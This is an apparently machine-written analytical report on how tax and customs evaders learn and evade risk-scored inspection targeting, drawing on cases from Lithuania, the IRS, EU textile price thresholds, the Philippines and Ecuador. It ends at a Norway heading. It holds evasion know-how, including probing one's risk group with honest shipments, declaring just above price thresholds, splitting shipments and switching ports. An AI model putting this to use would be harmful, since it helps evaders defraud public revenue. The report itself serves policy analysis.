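# How tax and customs evaders adapt to AI-driven inspection targeting

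## How inspection targeting works and how evaders can learn it

Customs and tax authorities rely on declarations. Importers declare what a container holds, where the goods come from and what they cost, and the authority uses this information to calculate the duty. Taxpayers declare their income and deductions. Some declarations are false, and officers have time to check only a small share, so every authority needs a way to choose which ones to inspect, a process called inspection targeting. Authorities increasingly start with a risk scorer, which is a rule or statistical model that assigns a number to each declaration, taxpayer or traveller. They use this number to decide whom to inspect.

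An evader is a person or firm that deliberately misdeclares or conceals something to avoid duty, tax or a prohibition. Evaders have good reason to find out what produces a high score, and then to change what they declare, which port or office they file with, or whose name they file under. Authorities have three main defences: they can keep the score secret, select some cases at random, and watch for changes in behaviour which suggest that evaders have learned what raises the score. Which of these is worth paying for depends a good deal on how selection works and what an outsider can discover about it.

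### From declaration to inspection

When all of Lithuania's border posts are operating, its customs service has about 1,000 X-ray images of trucks and railway wagons to analyse each day. One train can have 60 wagons, and analysts get at most 30 minutes for the whole train. *Smarter Screening*, a World Trade Organization case study, describes how the service now processes these images. A new scan opens a case in DIRVA, an image-analysis system that the service built with a Lithuanian contractor. The software checks whether the image is usable, identifies the type of vehicle, reads the wagon number and finds the matching customs declaration. A model then gives the wagon a percentage risk score and draws a box around any suspicious object. DIRVA ranks the wagons by risk, and an analyst at headquarters decides which ones officers should open. After the physical inspection, the result goes back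 into DIRVA, where the service can use it to test the model and train the next version.

That last step closes the feedback loop. The system turns data into a score, the authority inspects or releases, and the inspection results shape later scores.

Tax offices follow the same path, but their results take much longer to come back. At the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), most of the AI tools for compliance produce a risk score or a recommendation, and an official then decides whether to open an audit, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), gives the timing for one model, which goes through individual returns and picks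 out the three issues on a return that most deserve an auditor's attention. For tax year 2021, the first audits could begin in October 2022 and the model made its last run in February 2023, so only audits that opened and closed within those few months could have been used to improve it. Large-business audits that closed in fiscal 2023 had taken more than a year on average. TIGTA still wanted the IRS to use the results, at least to drop issues that never yield anything and add those that examiners keep finding on their own, and the IRS agreed, subject to staffing.

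### Selective labels and drift

In machine learning, a label is the right answer attached to an example, here "false" or "honest". Only an inspection produces a label, so the authority learns the truth only about the declarations it inspects. This is called the selective labels problem. If officers inspect none of 10,000 low-scoring declarations, the records will show no fraud among them, whether the true number of false declarations is zero or 2,000. A model trained on those records will keep giving such declarations low scores, officers will keep leaving them uninspected, and any error can last for years.

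Scorers differ in how exposed they are to this. The older IRS score, the Discriminant Index Function, rests on audits from the National Research Program, which the IRS runs in order to get a statistically valid picture of taxpayers in general. Three newer IRS projects sidestep labels altogether. Their models train on the current year's returns without any audit results and pick out returns whose lines do not fit together in the usual way. That removes one problem and brings in another, since an unusual return need not be a false one. In a pilot of one such model for individual returns, TIGTA reports, audits brought in more tax per hour of work but also ended more often with no change to the return. (Authorities that do train on inspection results have remedies too, which the experiments with machine-learning selection of imports put to the test.)

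Drift is a change over time in the data, or in the link between the data and fraud, that makes an older model less accurate. Much of it has innocent causes, such as a new tax law that changes what ordinary returns look like or a new trade route that does the same for shipments. Evaders cause some of it, and both kinds can occur at once. After the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, China's direct share of American imports fell and the combined share of some forty other countries rose. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) attributes part of this shift to real changes in production and sourcing, and part to illegal transshipment, in which exporters send goods through a third country and claim a false origin there. Before 2018 an importer had less to gain by passing off Chinese goods as Vietnamese, so a model trained on older records would probably give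 little weight to a claim of Vietnamese origin as a warning sign.

Selective labels make drift hard to detect. If evaders move into a group that nobody inspects, the inspection results won't show the move. The authority may even record a fall in fraud, because evaders have left the groups it does inspect. Retraining helps only if new inspections supply the data. IRS officials told GAO that staff cuts would mean fewer audits, which might leave too few results to retrain models when new tax laws change how people behave. According to TIGTA, the IRS had tested its models before using them but had no adequate process for measuring their performance afterwards.

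### When evasion pays

Suppose an evader gains *g* if no inspection comes and loses *F* if an inspection exposes the false declaration, both measured against declaring honestly. Let *p* be the inspection rate, the probability that the authority inspects a given declaration. The expected gain from evading is

(1 − p) × g − p × F = g − p × (g + F)

and this is positive as long as *p* is below g/(g + F). That ratio is the deterrence threshold, the inspection rate above which evasion no longer pays for this evader.

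If an evader avoids 10,000 in duty and would owe that duty plus a penalty of 20,000 if caught, the inspection rate needed to deter the evasion is 10,000/30,000, or one third. If the authority inspects 5% of declarations, the evader can expect to gain 10,000 − 0.05 × 30,000 = 8,500 each time. To deter the evasion at 5%, the penalty would have to rise to 190,000.

The calculation assumes that an inspection always finds the fraud. If officers find it only half the time, the inspection rate has to reach two thirds, and if they find it less than one time in three, no inspection rate is high enough. The calculation also assumes that the evader cares only about the average financial gain. Fear of prison, or of losing a trusted-trader licence, raises *F*, which helps the authority.

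An average inspection rate of 5% can deter evasion even when the threshold is one third, if the authority concentrates its inspections. For example, an authority might receive 100,000 declarations, carry out 5,000 inspections, and use a scorer that puts 10,000 of the declarations in a risky group.

| Group | Declarations | Inspections | Inspection rate | Expected gain from evading 10,000 in duty |
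|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% | −2,000 |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 1,000 | 1.1% | +9,667 |
| Same budget spread evenly | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% | +8,500 |

Everybody in the risky group now does better by declaring honestly. This works as long as the people who want to evade stay in that group. The group can't be widened much, because 5,000 inspections are only enough to inspect one third of the declarations in a group that makes up at most 15% of the total. An evader who finds out where the low rate applies will move there. On these figures, it is worth spending up to 9,667 per declaration on a new shell company or a longer shipping route to get from the first row to the second. This is called displacement, where evasion shifts to another place, channel or method after one comes under closer scrutiny.

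The same table shows a drawback of secrecy. An importer in the risky group who knows only the overall inspection rate of 5% will expect to gain 8,500 and will go ahead. The authority will catch four in ten such declarations and collect penalties, but it will not have deterred anyone. To be deterred, risky importers have to know, or at least suspect, that officers are watching them in particular. Random inspections, which select declarations with a known probability whatever their risk score, limit the damage at the low-risk end by setting a minimum inspection rate. The designers of patrols at American airports worked out how to choose such probabilities well.

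### How an evader can learn the score

An evader needs only a rough idea of which declarations get through, not the model itself, and the easiest way to get that idea is to watch what happens to their own. Honest shipments make good tests because an inspection only delays them. At the rates in the table, an importer in the risky group has a 0.6% chance of getting ten shipments in a row through without an inspection, compared with 89% for an importer in the other group. Ten shipments are therefore enough for an importer to tell which group they are in. Smaller differences take more shipments to detect. The chance that fifty shipments in a row pass without an inspection is 57% at an inspection rate of 1.1% and 8% at a rate of 5%, so luck could mislead an importer even after fifty shipments.

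Frequent traders have many chances to learn how targeting works. Someone who files one tax return a year, and hears about an audit a year or two later if at all, learns almost nothing. TIGTA gives the audit rate for large, complex American partnerships as 0.1% for tax year 2019. At that rate, a single partnership would be audited once every thousand years on average, while an adviser with 500 such clients would see an audit about every two years and could compare notes with other advisers. Customs brokers and tax preparers routinely pool experience in this way, mostly because clients want to know which papers an officer is likely to ask for, but evaders can use the same knowledge.

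Some authorities publish the rule, either because the law requires it or because they want people to comply with it. Others disclose only parts of it. TIGTA's public report, which blacks out the more sensitive passages, names the IRS models and the kinds of return each one covers, including the range of company assets for the corporate model (10 million to 250 million dollars). It shows which returns the models score, but not what raises a score. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (Shaikh, 2025) reports that the IRS has resisted disclosing more for fear that taxpayers would reverse-engineer its methods. As of June 2025, the IRS also kept 65 of its 126 AI projects off the public list because they were either too sensitive to report or exempt as research.

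Evaders can also learn about targeting from insiders. A bribed or frightened officer can tell a smuggler whether a particular container is up for inspection, which is more useful than any general knowledge of the rule. Nobody can say with confidence how often this happens. Freight News' *Integrity in customs is a cornerstone of trade resilience* describes a World Customs Organization (WCO) survey of customs staff in which up to 20% of officials in some administrations acknowledged threats or pressure from organised crime, though this doesn't show that they leaked anything. The IRS takes the risk seriously enough to run two AI tools that look for suspicious activity by users inside its own systems.

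Evaders who learn what raises their risk score can change only what they declare, or they can change their conduct. An importer of Chinese goods might present a certificate of origin that falsely names Vietnam, or might move the factory there. A trader who invents expenses might trim them until they look ordinary, or might stop inventing them. The score falls either way, so an authority cannot tell from falling scores, or from declared values rising to the level it wants, whether people have become more honest. It needs evidence that the declarant did not write, such as a physical inspection or a bank's records.

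Some cases fall in between. The White House report criticizes "screwdriver factories", plants that do light assembly mainly to give goods a new origin. The assembly is real, and the report concedes that some of these imports meet the letter of the law on origin.

### How widely authorities use such scores

AI use has become normal among tax administrations within a decade. In the OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), which covers 58 jurisdictions, the share using it rose from 9% in 2016 to 69% in 2023, when another 24% were implementing it. The OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) gives a figure of over 90%, but this comes from the same survey and counts both groups, so it is also for 2023. *Harnessing AI and Data for Tax Administration* (2026), from the International Growth Centre, a research body, cites a lower figure of 48.5% for active users, taken from a separate OECD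 inventory of tax technology.

A tax administration that uses AI may have only a chatbot that answers questions about refunds, so counts of specific uses are more informative about targeting. Bloomberg Government's *AI Used Most in Tax Administrations for Evasion, Fraud Detection* (2025) reports that 79% of the OECD members that use AI apply it to enforcement and compliance. The OECD's *Welcome to the tech enabled tax administration of the future* (2025) reports that slightly more than half of tax administrations say they use analytics to detect fraud in real time. The IRS listed 10 AI projects in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025. GAO counted 43 of those 126 as projects for tax compliance and fraud, 18 of them in operation.

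Customs services appear to be further behind. The WCO surveyed its 186 members in spring 2024, and 116 answered. Only 12 had fully deployed AI or machine learning, while 43 were developing or piloting it and 45 were considering it (WCO, 2024). The WTO's *Big data, data analytics, artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2022) had put the share of customs authorities using such tools at around half, but that figure combines AI with big data analytics, which is much more common. The 2024 count is now old too. Korea's customs service already uses AI routinely to profile the risk of cargo, passengers and traders, according to the OECD's *Strengthening Supply Chains through Efficiency, Resilience, AI and Environmental Performance*.

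Some of the systems in these counts follow fixed rules instead of learning from data. An official writes a rule, for example to inspect any shipment with a declared price below a certain level, and it stays the same until somebody rewrites it, so an evader who works it out can use it for a long time. The price thresholds at European ports and Spain's monitoring threshold for firms are of this type. Lithuania's DIRVA learns from examples, and inspection results can go into its later training. The three newer IRS projects also learn, but from the returns themselves, so an evader has to resemble other taxpayers to pass, regardless of whom the IRS caught last year. The older IRS score falls in between, because statisticians derived its formula from audit data but computers apply the same formula to every return. It is unclear which type some widely used tools are. WCO News' *Protecting Society*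 (2026) reports that the WCO's Cargo Targeting System, which analyses manifests and waybills, runs in 26 administrations, but it describes risk management only in general terms that would fit either type.

The most ambitious current plan is the AI "Detective Border" against transshipment, which the White House trade office announced in August 2026. The system would compare the declared origin of goods with their routing history, check whether the supposed factory could have made the quantity shipped, trace who owns the companies involved, and match X-ray images and packaging against the paperwork. By the White House's account, Customs and Border Protection, the American border agency, already uses AI in its targeting systems and in scanning containers. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) makes clear that the single platform that would join these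 parts is still in development, although the White House describes it sometimes in the present tense and sometimes in the future.

The White House complains that evaders earn profits far larger than any eventual fines, and that they can dissolve a shell company and disappear. This means *F* is small in the formula. If an evader actually pays a penalty of a tenth of the evaded duty, the deterrence threshold is 91%, and no scorer can direct officers to nine in ten of an evader's shipments for long. A presidential order of June 2026 demands larger bonds, assets inside the United States and disclosure of ownership. These make penalties harder to escape, so the order may do as much for deterrence as the AI.

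There is little evidence so far that these methods work. The border agency found discrepancies in 323,677 shipments after their release in the first 526 days of the second Trump administration, up from 93,744 in the previous 526 days. Better targeting could explain the rise, but so could more evasion, because tariffs went up sharply in the same period and gave importers more reason to cheat. Estimates of the trade at issue range from $40 billion to $303 billion a year, partly because they count different things. The White House concedes that it cannot yet measure the net effect of its tariffs and enforcement on transshipment.

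## Price thresholds at European ports and inspection before shipment in the Philippines

The European Union ended its quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing on 1 January 2005. By April 2007 its anti-fraud office, OLAF, was warning member states that Chinese clothes and shoes were being declared at implausibly low prices. In most cases OLAF had examined, importers declared well under 50 US cents per kilogram, and some declared under 10 cents. Duty on these goods is a percentage of their value, so understating the price reduces the duty in proportion. Most of the importers were shell companies, and investigators who checked their registered addresses often found no business there.

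The dispute that followed is unusually well documented because it ended in a lawsuit. *Commission v United Kingdom* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in case C-213/19, describes the price test that OLAF recommended, Britain's failure to apply it, and the movement of goods towards British ports.

### The lowest acceptable price

OLAF wanted a test that a customs officer in any port could apply from the declaration alone. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre did the research behind it, and the method has four steps:

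1. Take one of the 495 product codes for textiles and footwear, and collect the monthly value and weight of imports from China into each member state over 48 months.
2. Estimate one price per kilogram for each member state from those months.
3. Remove unusually high and low values and average the national prices, counting every state equally. The result is the cleaned average price.
4. Halve it to get the lowest acceptable price. Officers should check any consignment with a declared price below this level before they release it.

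Prodromídis and Lappas (2024), in *The Statistical Tool Used in the EU to Estimate Fair Import Prices*, describe the estimate for each state as a regression with no constant term. For each month, V is the value of the imports, Q is their weight and e is an error:

V = p × Q + e

Ordinary least squares minimizes the sum of squared errors by setting the price p = ΣVQ / ΣQ². Each month's price therefore counts in proportion to the square of the weight imported that month, so a few months of heavy imports can largely determine the estimate.

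OLAF's evidence included women's trousers declared at €0.91 per kilogram, less than 5% of the EU average, according to BusinessDay. Suppose the average is €20 per kilogram, so that the threshold is €10, and a 10-tonne consignment is subject to a 12% duty.

| Declared price per kg | Declared value | Duty paid | Duty evaded if the goods are worth €20 per kg | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
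| €0.91 | €9,100 | €1,092 | €22,908 | Yes |
| €10.01 | €100,100 | €12,012 | €11,988 | No |
| €20.00 | €200,000 | €24,000 | €0 | No |

An importer who knows the threshold can declare €10.01 and still evade half the duty. Importers can estimate the threshold closely without a leak, because descriptions of the method and the trade statistics it uses are public. Even so, the authority benefits from the threshold, because this importer now pays eleven times as much as before.

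False declarations also enter the trade statistics, so they lower the average price that officers compare declarations with. Giving every member state equal weight in that average limits the effect. Suppose trousers have a price of €20.50 in 27 of the 28 countries then in the EU and €6.50 in the other, where most of the fraud takes place. Leaving aside the removal of outliers, the equally weighted average is €20 and the threshold, at half the average, is €10. If the average is weighted by volume instead and that one country takes half of all imports, the average falls to €13.50 and the threshold to €6.75. A threshold based on that country's imports alone would be €3.25. OLAF similarly warned member states in February 2015 that national averages were hiding clear cases of undervaluation.

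Prodromídis and Lappas point out that equal weighting pushes the average price up, because a small country that buys little and gets no bulk discount counts as much as a large one that gets the discount. They also object that the method treats four years of prices as if they came from a single year, doesn't account for quality, and accepts regressions on as few as four observations. These faults are serious when the estimate is used to value a particular shirt, but they do less harm when it is used only to choose which containers to open, because the officer who opens one can see the shirt.

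### The goods move to Britain

Member states used the thresholds in a joint operation in 2011. Britain took part but did not apply them. It applied the thresholds for one month in early 2014, during an operation called Snake, then went back to releasing the goods and claiming the missing duty afterwards.

A claim for duty made after goods are released is worth very little against a shell company. An importer who winds up the company before the bill arrives keeps the gain even if officers find the fraud, so a higher rate of inspection after release makes no difference. Notes of a June 2014 meeting record British officials' view that they were unlikely to recover any of the debts. Before release, officers can hold the goods or demand a deposit to cover the duty that may be due. The deposits Britain took during Operation Snake came to 0.4% of the extra duty it later claimed.

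The European Court of Auditors (2017), in *Import procedures*, found that 88% of British import declarations in 2015 went through simplified procedures, with no controls at release. Of the remaining declarations, 99.77% cleared within an hour.

OLAF's investigation, which finished in March 2017, found that undervalued imports into Britain had grown substantially between 2013 and 2016, when other countries brought in the thresholds. By 2016 more than half of the Chinese textiles and footwear entering Britain had a declared price below the threshold, and OLAF attributed about 80% of the EU's duty losses from this fraud to Britain. It estimated the British losses at €325 million in 2013, €480 million in 2014, €535 million in 2015 and €647 million in 2016.

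OLAF also compared how often importers used customs procedure 42 in Britain and across the EU. Under this procedure, an importer pays duty in the country where the goods enter the EU, and VAT falls due in the destination country. In 2016 importers used it for 87% of low-value imports of these goods into Britain, but for only 15% of all imports of such goods across the member states. This comparison exaggerates the difference because only the British figure is limited to suspicious goods. The auditors cite a fairer comparison, also from OLAF, in which importers used the procedure for 57% of suspected undervalued imports across the EU. Britain's share was still higher, but by much less.

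The 87% is more useful as evidence that most of the goods were not for British buyers. The auditors describe containers that landed in Hamburg, travelled under seal to Dover, cleared customs there without any checks, and then went back across the Channel to Poland or Slovakia. It is hard to think of a reason for a trader supplying Poland from China to make that detour, except the difference in controls.

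Trade volumes fit the same account. Between 2007 and 2016, British imports of these goods rose by 358,000 tonnes, while combined imports into the other four countries the auditors visited (Spain, Italy, Poland and Romania) fell by 264,000 tonnes. However, these figures leave out the other 23 EU countries, and the auditors chose the five partly because undervaluation was common there. Undervalued goods also still entered the other four countries. The auditors examined 30 suspicious imports from 2015 in each of the five countries and found all of them heavily undervalued. Some cotton clothes had a declared price below that of raw cotton.

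As soon as British officers announced that they would physically check goods at Felixstowe before release, importers sent their containers to ports in other member states. In October 2016 HMRC, the British tax and customs authority, challenged two traders' declarations in a trial operation, and both stopped trading immediately. The Court describes criminal networks that watched for signs of such checks and moved their goods to another port when they saw any.

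HMRC finally introduced its own price thresholds on 12 October 2017. It based them on British import prices and applied them only to traders it already suspected. Commission inspectors later checked 25 declarations with extremely low values from the first twelve weeks and found that the thresholds had flagged only 7. The other 18 containers had gone through unchallenged. HMRC replied that it had since added more traders, product codes and ports, and that by April 2018 it would have caught 11 of the 18. A list of names is a poor basis for targeting because an evader can get a new name by registering another company. Several traders stopped importing once HMRC listed them, but this doesn't show that the people behind them stopped too.

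### Britain's objections and the Court's decision

Britain argued that the thresholds were optional and too crude. Some well-known high street retailers legitimately import cheap clothes, and 11.2% of their volume fell below the lowest acceptable price. HMRC preferred to focus on a small group of importers, since 129 of 20,000 traders accounted for the great majority of the imports in question.

The Court agreed that the thresholds were not binding, but held that a country that declined to use them needed something at least as effective. Until October 2017, Britain had applied no risk profile before release, apart from a few short operations. As for the retailers, the Court considered an 11.2% rate of false alarms reasonable for a tool used only to choose which declarations to verify. It found that Britain had broken EU law by failing to check these goods before releasing them.

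Britain also argued that proper checks would have raised no money, and that the EU had therefore lost nothing, because the importers' business depended on evading duty and they would have stayed away. The Court refused to speculate and considered only the duty owed on goods that actually arrived. That may be the right way to settle a debt between governments, but Britain's point matters when measuring what inspection targeting achieves. Better targeting would have collected less than the duty missing from undervalued imports, because some of those imports would have gone elsewhere or never come.

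The Commission claimed losses of €2.68 billion for November 2011 to October 2017, while Britain admitted to about €145 million at most. They largely agreed on which goods were suspicious, but disagreed about what those goods were really worth. Using Britain's thresholds to identify suspicious goods would have cut the Commission's figure for 2015 to 2017 by less than 5%. The Commission replaced each false price with the full cleaned average, while Britain used the lowest price that looked legitimate. In the trousers example, using €20 gives a loss of €22,908 and using €10 gives €10,908.

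To show that the goods were cheap and of poor quality, Britain produced an analysis of 94 items, most of them inferior to what a discount retailer sells. Officers had collected 70 of the 94 in the operation that began in October 2017, after the period in dispute. The Court held that the items could not represent six years of imports, and that Britain lacked better evidence because it had not inspected the goods. This is another instance of the selective labels problem, and here the authority that failed to collect the labels bore the consequences.

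The Court accepted the average price as a basis for estimating losses, but told the Commission to count only goods that both methods treated as undervalued. It also rejected all seven yearly sums in the claim. For 2011 to 2014, the Commission had claimed €1 billion, but its argument covered only £193 million in payment demands that Britain had issued and then cancelled. For 2015 to 2017, it had failed to deduct debts still on Britain's books. The yearly losses from 2013 to 2016 are therefore OLAF's estimates, which Prodromídis and Lappas mistakenly present as amounts the Court ordered Britain to pay.

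The same two researchers also check the total by comparing Chinese export figures with European import figures. In 2015 China reported textile exports to the EU worth $41.2 billion, while EU countries reported imports worth $36.0 billion. A duty of 11% to 12% on the gap for 2012 to 2017, including footwear, comes to roughly what the Commission wanted from Britain alone, which would mean that other EU countries lost little. The researchers suspect that some of the gap isn't evasion, because Chinese exporters could collect larger subsidies by overstating their sales. But import figures, unlike export figures, normally include freight and insurance, so the recorded gap probably understates the real one.

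Britain paid €678 million in June 2022, about €700 million in January 2023 and a final €1.2 billion in February 2023, according to *UK settles long running dispute with EU over fraudulent Chinese imports*. The Treasury minister John Glen told Parliament that the last payment was interest and gave the exact sum (Glen, 2023, *2023 Statement on Customs Fraud and the European Union*).

### Did importers aim just above the threshold?

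Importers in Britain had no reason to keep their declared prices above the lowest acceptable price, because nobody was checking. Of the goods below that price, about 70% by volume were declared at no more than a tenth of the EU average price.

In countries that applied the thresholds with thorough checks, the auditors found that average declared prices rose. This could mean that evaders had raised their declared prices to a safe level, but it could equally mean that the cheapest goods had gone elsewhere. If a country imports 40 tonnes at €1 per kilogram and 60 tonnes at €15, the average is €9.40. If the 40 tonnes then go to a port in another country, the average rises to €15 without any change in declared prices. Telling the two explanations apart would require plotting the declared price of each consignment before and after a country adopted the threshold, and looking for a new cluster just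 above it. No such plot has turned up for Europe, so it remains a prediction that evaders would declare €10.01. Evidence from the Philippines shows this kind of behaviour more directly.

### From Britain to Piraeus?

Fraud in the same kinds of goods has continued since Britain left the customs union. In 2025 the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), which prosecutes crimes against the EU budget, seized containers of Chinese goods at the Greek port of Piraeus in an investigation called Calypso. In April 2026 OLAF (2026) reported on a Polish case involving undeclared textiles, shoes and electric bicycles. The case began with a tip from Polish customs about suspected misuse of customs procedures and led to enforcement action by the EPPO. A price threshold cannot catch undeclared goods, because they have no declared price to test.

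None of these cases shows that the British trade moved to Piraeus. The similarity of the goods is weak evidence, since Chinese clothes and shoes enter through every large European port. Stronger evidence would be the same people or final buyers in both places, or low-priced imports rising in Greece just as they fell in Britain after October 2017.

A couple of hints point towards a move. Wahl (2022), in *OLAF Detects Major Customs and VAT Fraud with Textiles from China*, describes nearly 2,000 consignments of undervalued textiles and shoes that British companies brought in through various EU ports, a scheme that touched 11 member states. That is what a trade leaving Britain might look like, although networks that had always used several ports would look the same. And in 2024 the Greek research centre where Prodromídis and Lappas work was already worried about rising Greek imports and EU requests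 to revise their prices upwards. (It advises the Greek finance ministry, so it had an interest in finding fault with the method.)

### Inspection before shipment in the Philippines

The Philippine government had a different problem with a threshold. In the late 1980s it hired private inspectors to check the value and classification of goods before they left the country of origin. Philippine customs officers still collected the duty and could ignore the inspectors' figures, possibly for a bribe. From November 1989 to February 1992, the programme covered only shipments from nine Asian origins, including Japan, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea, and exempted any declared at less than $5,000.

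Importers took advantage of the exemption by splitting large orders into small batches or by declaring shipments worth somewhat more than $5,000 at a little less than that. The government responded by lowering the limit to $2,500 on 2 May 1990 and to $500 on 1 November, both times without warning. These changes extended inspection to shipments from the nine origins worth between $500 and $5,000.

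In *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, Yang (2008) used records of individual shipments to study what importers did after the change. The comparison group was shipments from all other countries, which needed no inspection before or after it.

After the first cut to the limit, declared values shifted in a way that the European evidence doesn't show. For the nine origins, the share of imports declared between $2,500 and $5,000 fell, and the share between $500 and $2,500 jumped. When the limit came down again in November, the share between $500 and $2,500 dropped as sharply as it had risen. Nothing similar happened in the comparison group. Importers had clearly been choosing their declared values to fit the rule, and they adjusted quickly.

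After November, importers evading duty needed another way to avoid inspection, and many seem to have used the export processing zones. Licensed manufacturers in these zones could import materials without duty or inspection because they were expected to export the finished product. Local informants told Yang that some of these goods ended up on the domestic market.

| Share of import value | Nine inspected origins, before and after | All other countries, before and after | Difference between the changes |
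|---|---|---|---|
| Declared value $500 to $5,000 | 5.07% → 3.67% | 1.89% → 1.92% | −1.42 points |
| Declared value under $500 | 0.25% → 0.30% | 0.11% → 0.14% | +0.02 points |
| Bound for export processing zones | 4.89% → 9.09% | 5.24% → 5.73% | +3.71 points |

In Yang's main estimates, which weight each country and product by its imports before the reform, shipments between $500 and $5,000 fell by 1.7% of total imports from the nine origins, and shipments to the zones rose by 2.7% of that total. Adding the tiny change below $500 gives a net rise of about 1 point, with a standard error of 1.3, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 3.5. Yang concludes only that he cannot rule out zero change. The figure measures trade through channels that allow evasion, so it also counts legal avoidance, such as a factory moving into a zone and exporting what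 it made.

### Why some evaders switch and others give up

Splitting shipments is cheap to start, but every extra batch costs more in packing, freight and paperwork. A zone is the other way round: getting a licence, or finding a licensed firm willing to help, is expensive, but after that each shipment is cheap. Yang builds a small model on this difference. Let *T* be the total duty on an importer's goods, *s* the share of the goods smuggled, *c* a running cost that rises with the square of that share, and *K* the fixed cost of the method:

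profit = T × s − c × s² − K

The most profitable share to smuggle is T/(2c), which yields a profit of T²/(4c) − K. Switching from method 1 to a method 2 with a lower running cost and a higher fixed cost pays when

T > 2 × √[c₁ × c₂ × (K₂ − K₁) / (c₁ − c₂)]

Suppose splitting has no fixed cost and the reform raises its running cost *c* from 120,000 to 200,000. The zone has a running cost of 100,000 and a fixed cost of 10,000.

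| Importer | Before the reform | Profit | After the reform | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of 60,000 at stake | Splits shipments, smuggles 25% | 7,500 | Splits shipments, smuggles 15% | 4,500 |
| Duty of 100,000 at stake | Splits shipments, smuggles 42% | 20,833 | Uses the zone, smuggles 50% | 15,000 |

The reform makes both importers worse off, but only the smaller one cheats less. The larger one now finds it worthwhile to pay for access to the zone, where smuggling costs it less than before. Together they evade 59,000 in duty after the reform, up from 56,667.

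The Philippine data fit this pattern. The shift into the zones was larger for products with higher tariffs and for products with larger import volumes. For a product group of about average volume, such as paper, a tariff 10 percentage points higher was associated with an extra shift of 1.6% of imports. The link with tariffs also counts against the innocent explanation that importers only wanted to avoid inspection delays, because a delay is equally inconvenient at any tariff.

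Yang estimates that lowering the limit cost the government a net $36.8 million from December 1990 to February 1992. The government gained about $21.9 million in duty on the smaller shipments and saved $2.7 million in inspection fees on shipments that moved elsewhere, but it lost $33.3 million in duty through the zones and paid $28.0 million for the new inspections. Each inspection cost at least $225, so at the average tariff of 17.8%, the fee exceeded the entire duty on any shipment worth less than about $1,260. Yang assumes that every diverted shipment would otherwise have paid the average tariff, which probably overstates the duty lost through the zones. But even if the shift into the zones was only 0.7 points, near the bottom of its statistical range, the lost duty would be about $9 million and the government would still have lost money overall.

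### How much timing can prove

OLAF's case that the fraud moved to Britain begins with the fact that British imports of suspiciously cheap goods rose as other countries tightened their checks. This timing is weak evidence on its own. The fraud might have grown anyway as the networks became better organised, and Britain, with almost no checks at release, was attractive to new evaders as well as to those leaving France or Spain. A stronger test would check, product by product, whether British imports jumped after each country adopted the thresholds. It would also follow some Chinese goods to which the thresholds did not apply, for comparison.

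The European case is convincing mainly because of evidence that does not depend on timing, especially the containers that went from Hamburg to Dover and back. This evidence establishes that goods were moved to avoid checks, but it is much less certain how many of the extra 358,000 tonnes were moved for that reason.

Yang compares the nine origins with others, uses two separate dates, and shows that the two groups were not already diverging in the eighteen months before the reform. The evidence for the fall and rise in declared values is about as clear as this kind of evidence can be. The evidence that the reform caused the move into the zones is weaker. Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers were opening factories across Southeast Asia in those years, and new factories in the zones would have imported more parts from home whatever the inspection rules. The link with tariffs makes the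 new factories unlikely to be the whole explanation, but they could account for some of the 2.7 points.

Officials chose the $5,000 limit and the 50% cut-off, and inspection results changed neither rule, although new trade statistics could change the European prices. A model that learns from inspection results, like those in later experiments with import selection, could not have detected the Philippine importers' move to the export zones either, because the programme exempted the zones and so produced no inspection results there to learn from.

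## What taxpayers learn from letters and audits in Ecuador, Norway and Senegal

Most taxpayers know much less than the Philippine importers, who knew exactly where the inspection limit was. Much of what taxpayers do know comes from their own dealings with the tax office, such as when it questions a figure by letter or audits one year's return. An audit can correct an honest misunderstanding of the rules. It also shows taxpayers which items the office can verify and, by elimination, which it can't, and it may change how likely they think another audit is. An adviser can pass all of this on to clients who have never been audited.

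After an audit, a taxpayer may stop claiming a false expense on the line the auditor corrected because they have become honest, or because they have moved the expense to a line that nobody checks. A falling risk score is ambiguous in the same way. To tell the two apart, a study has to look at the total tax paid or the taxpayer's true income.

### A letter about missing revenue in Ecuador

Tax offices increasingly compare what firms declare with third-party information, or records from someone other than the taxpayer, such as a customer or a customs service. In Ecuador, the tax authority told firms that such records showed more revenue than they had declared. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal found in *Dodging the Taxman* (2017) that the firms then declared more revenue but also raised their declared costs by nearly as much. Because the tax falls on profit, the authority collected very little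 extra.

Suppose a firm declared revenue of 500,000 and costs of 450,000, third-party records put its revenue at 600,000, and the tax rate is 25%.

| Return | Revenue | Costs | Profit | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500,000 | 450,000 | 50,000 | 12,500 |
| Revised, with the same costs | 600,000 | 450,000 | 150,000 | 37,500 |
| Revised, with 95,000 of extra costs | 600,000 | 545,000 | 55,000 | 13,750 |

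If the original costs were right, the missing revenue was worth 25,000 in tax, and the office gets 1,250 of it. But the firm's reported revenue now matches the third-party records exactly, so an office that judged its letters by how much unreported revenue they uncovered would count this one as a complete success.

Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*, cite the Ecuador study as evidence that taxpayers shift their evasion to items that are harder to verify. That is the natural reading, but some of the extra costs may be real. A wholesaler who keeps a sale off the books may keep the matching purchase off them too, and at a 5% profit margin would hide $95 of costs for every $100 of revenue. In that case the revised return is more accurate, and there was never much tax to collect. The returns alone can't show which explanation is right for a given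 firm, so somebody has to check the costs against suppliers' records. The returns do show that declared revenue is a poor measure of whether the letters worked.

Comparing profit margins within a trade would catch some of these firms. In the example, the firm declares a margin of 10% on its original return and about 9% on the revised one, but its true margin is 25%. Both returns would stand out if similar firms declared 25%, but not if most of them also inflated their costs.

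### Random audits in Norway

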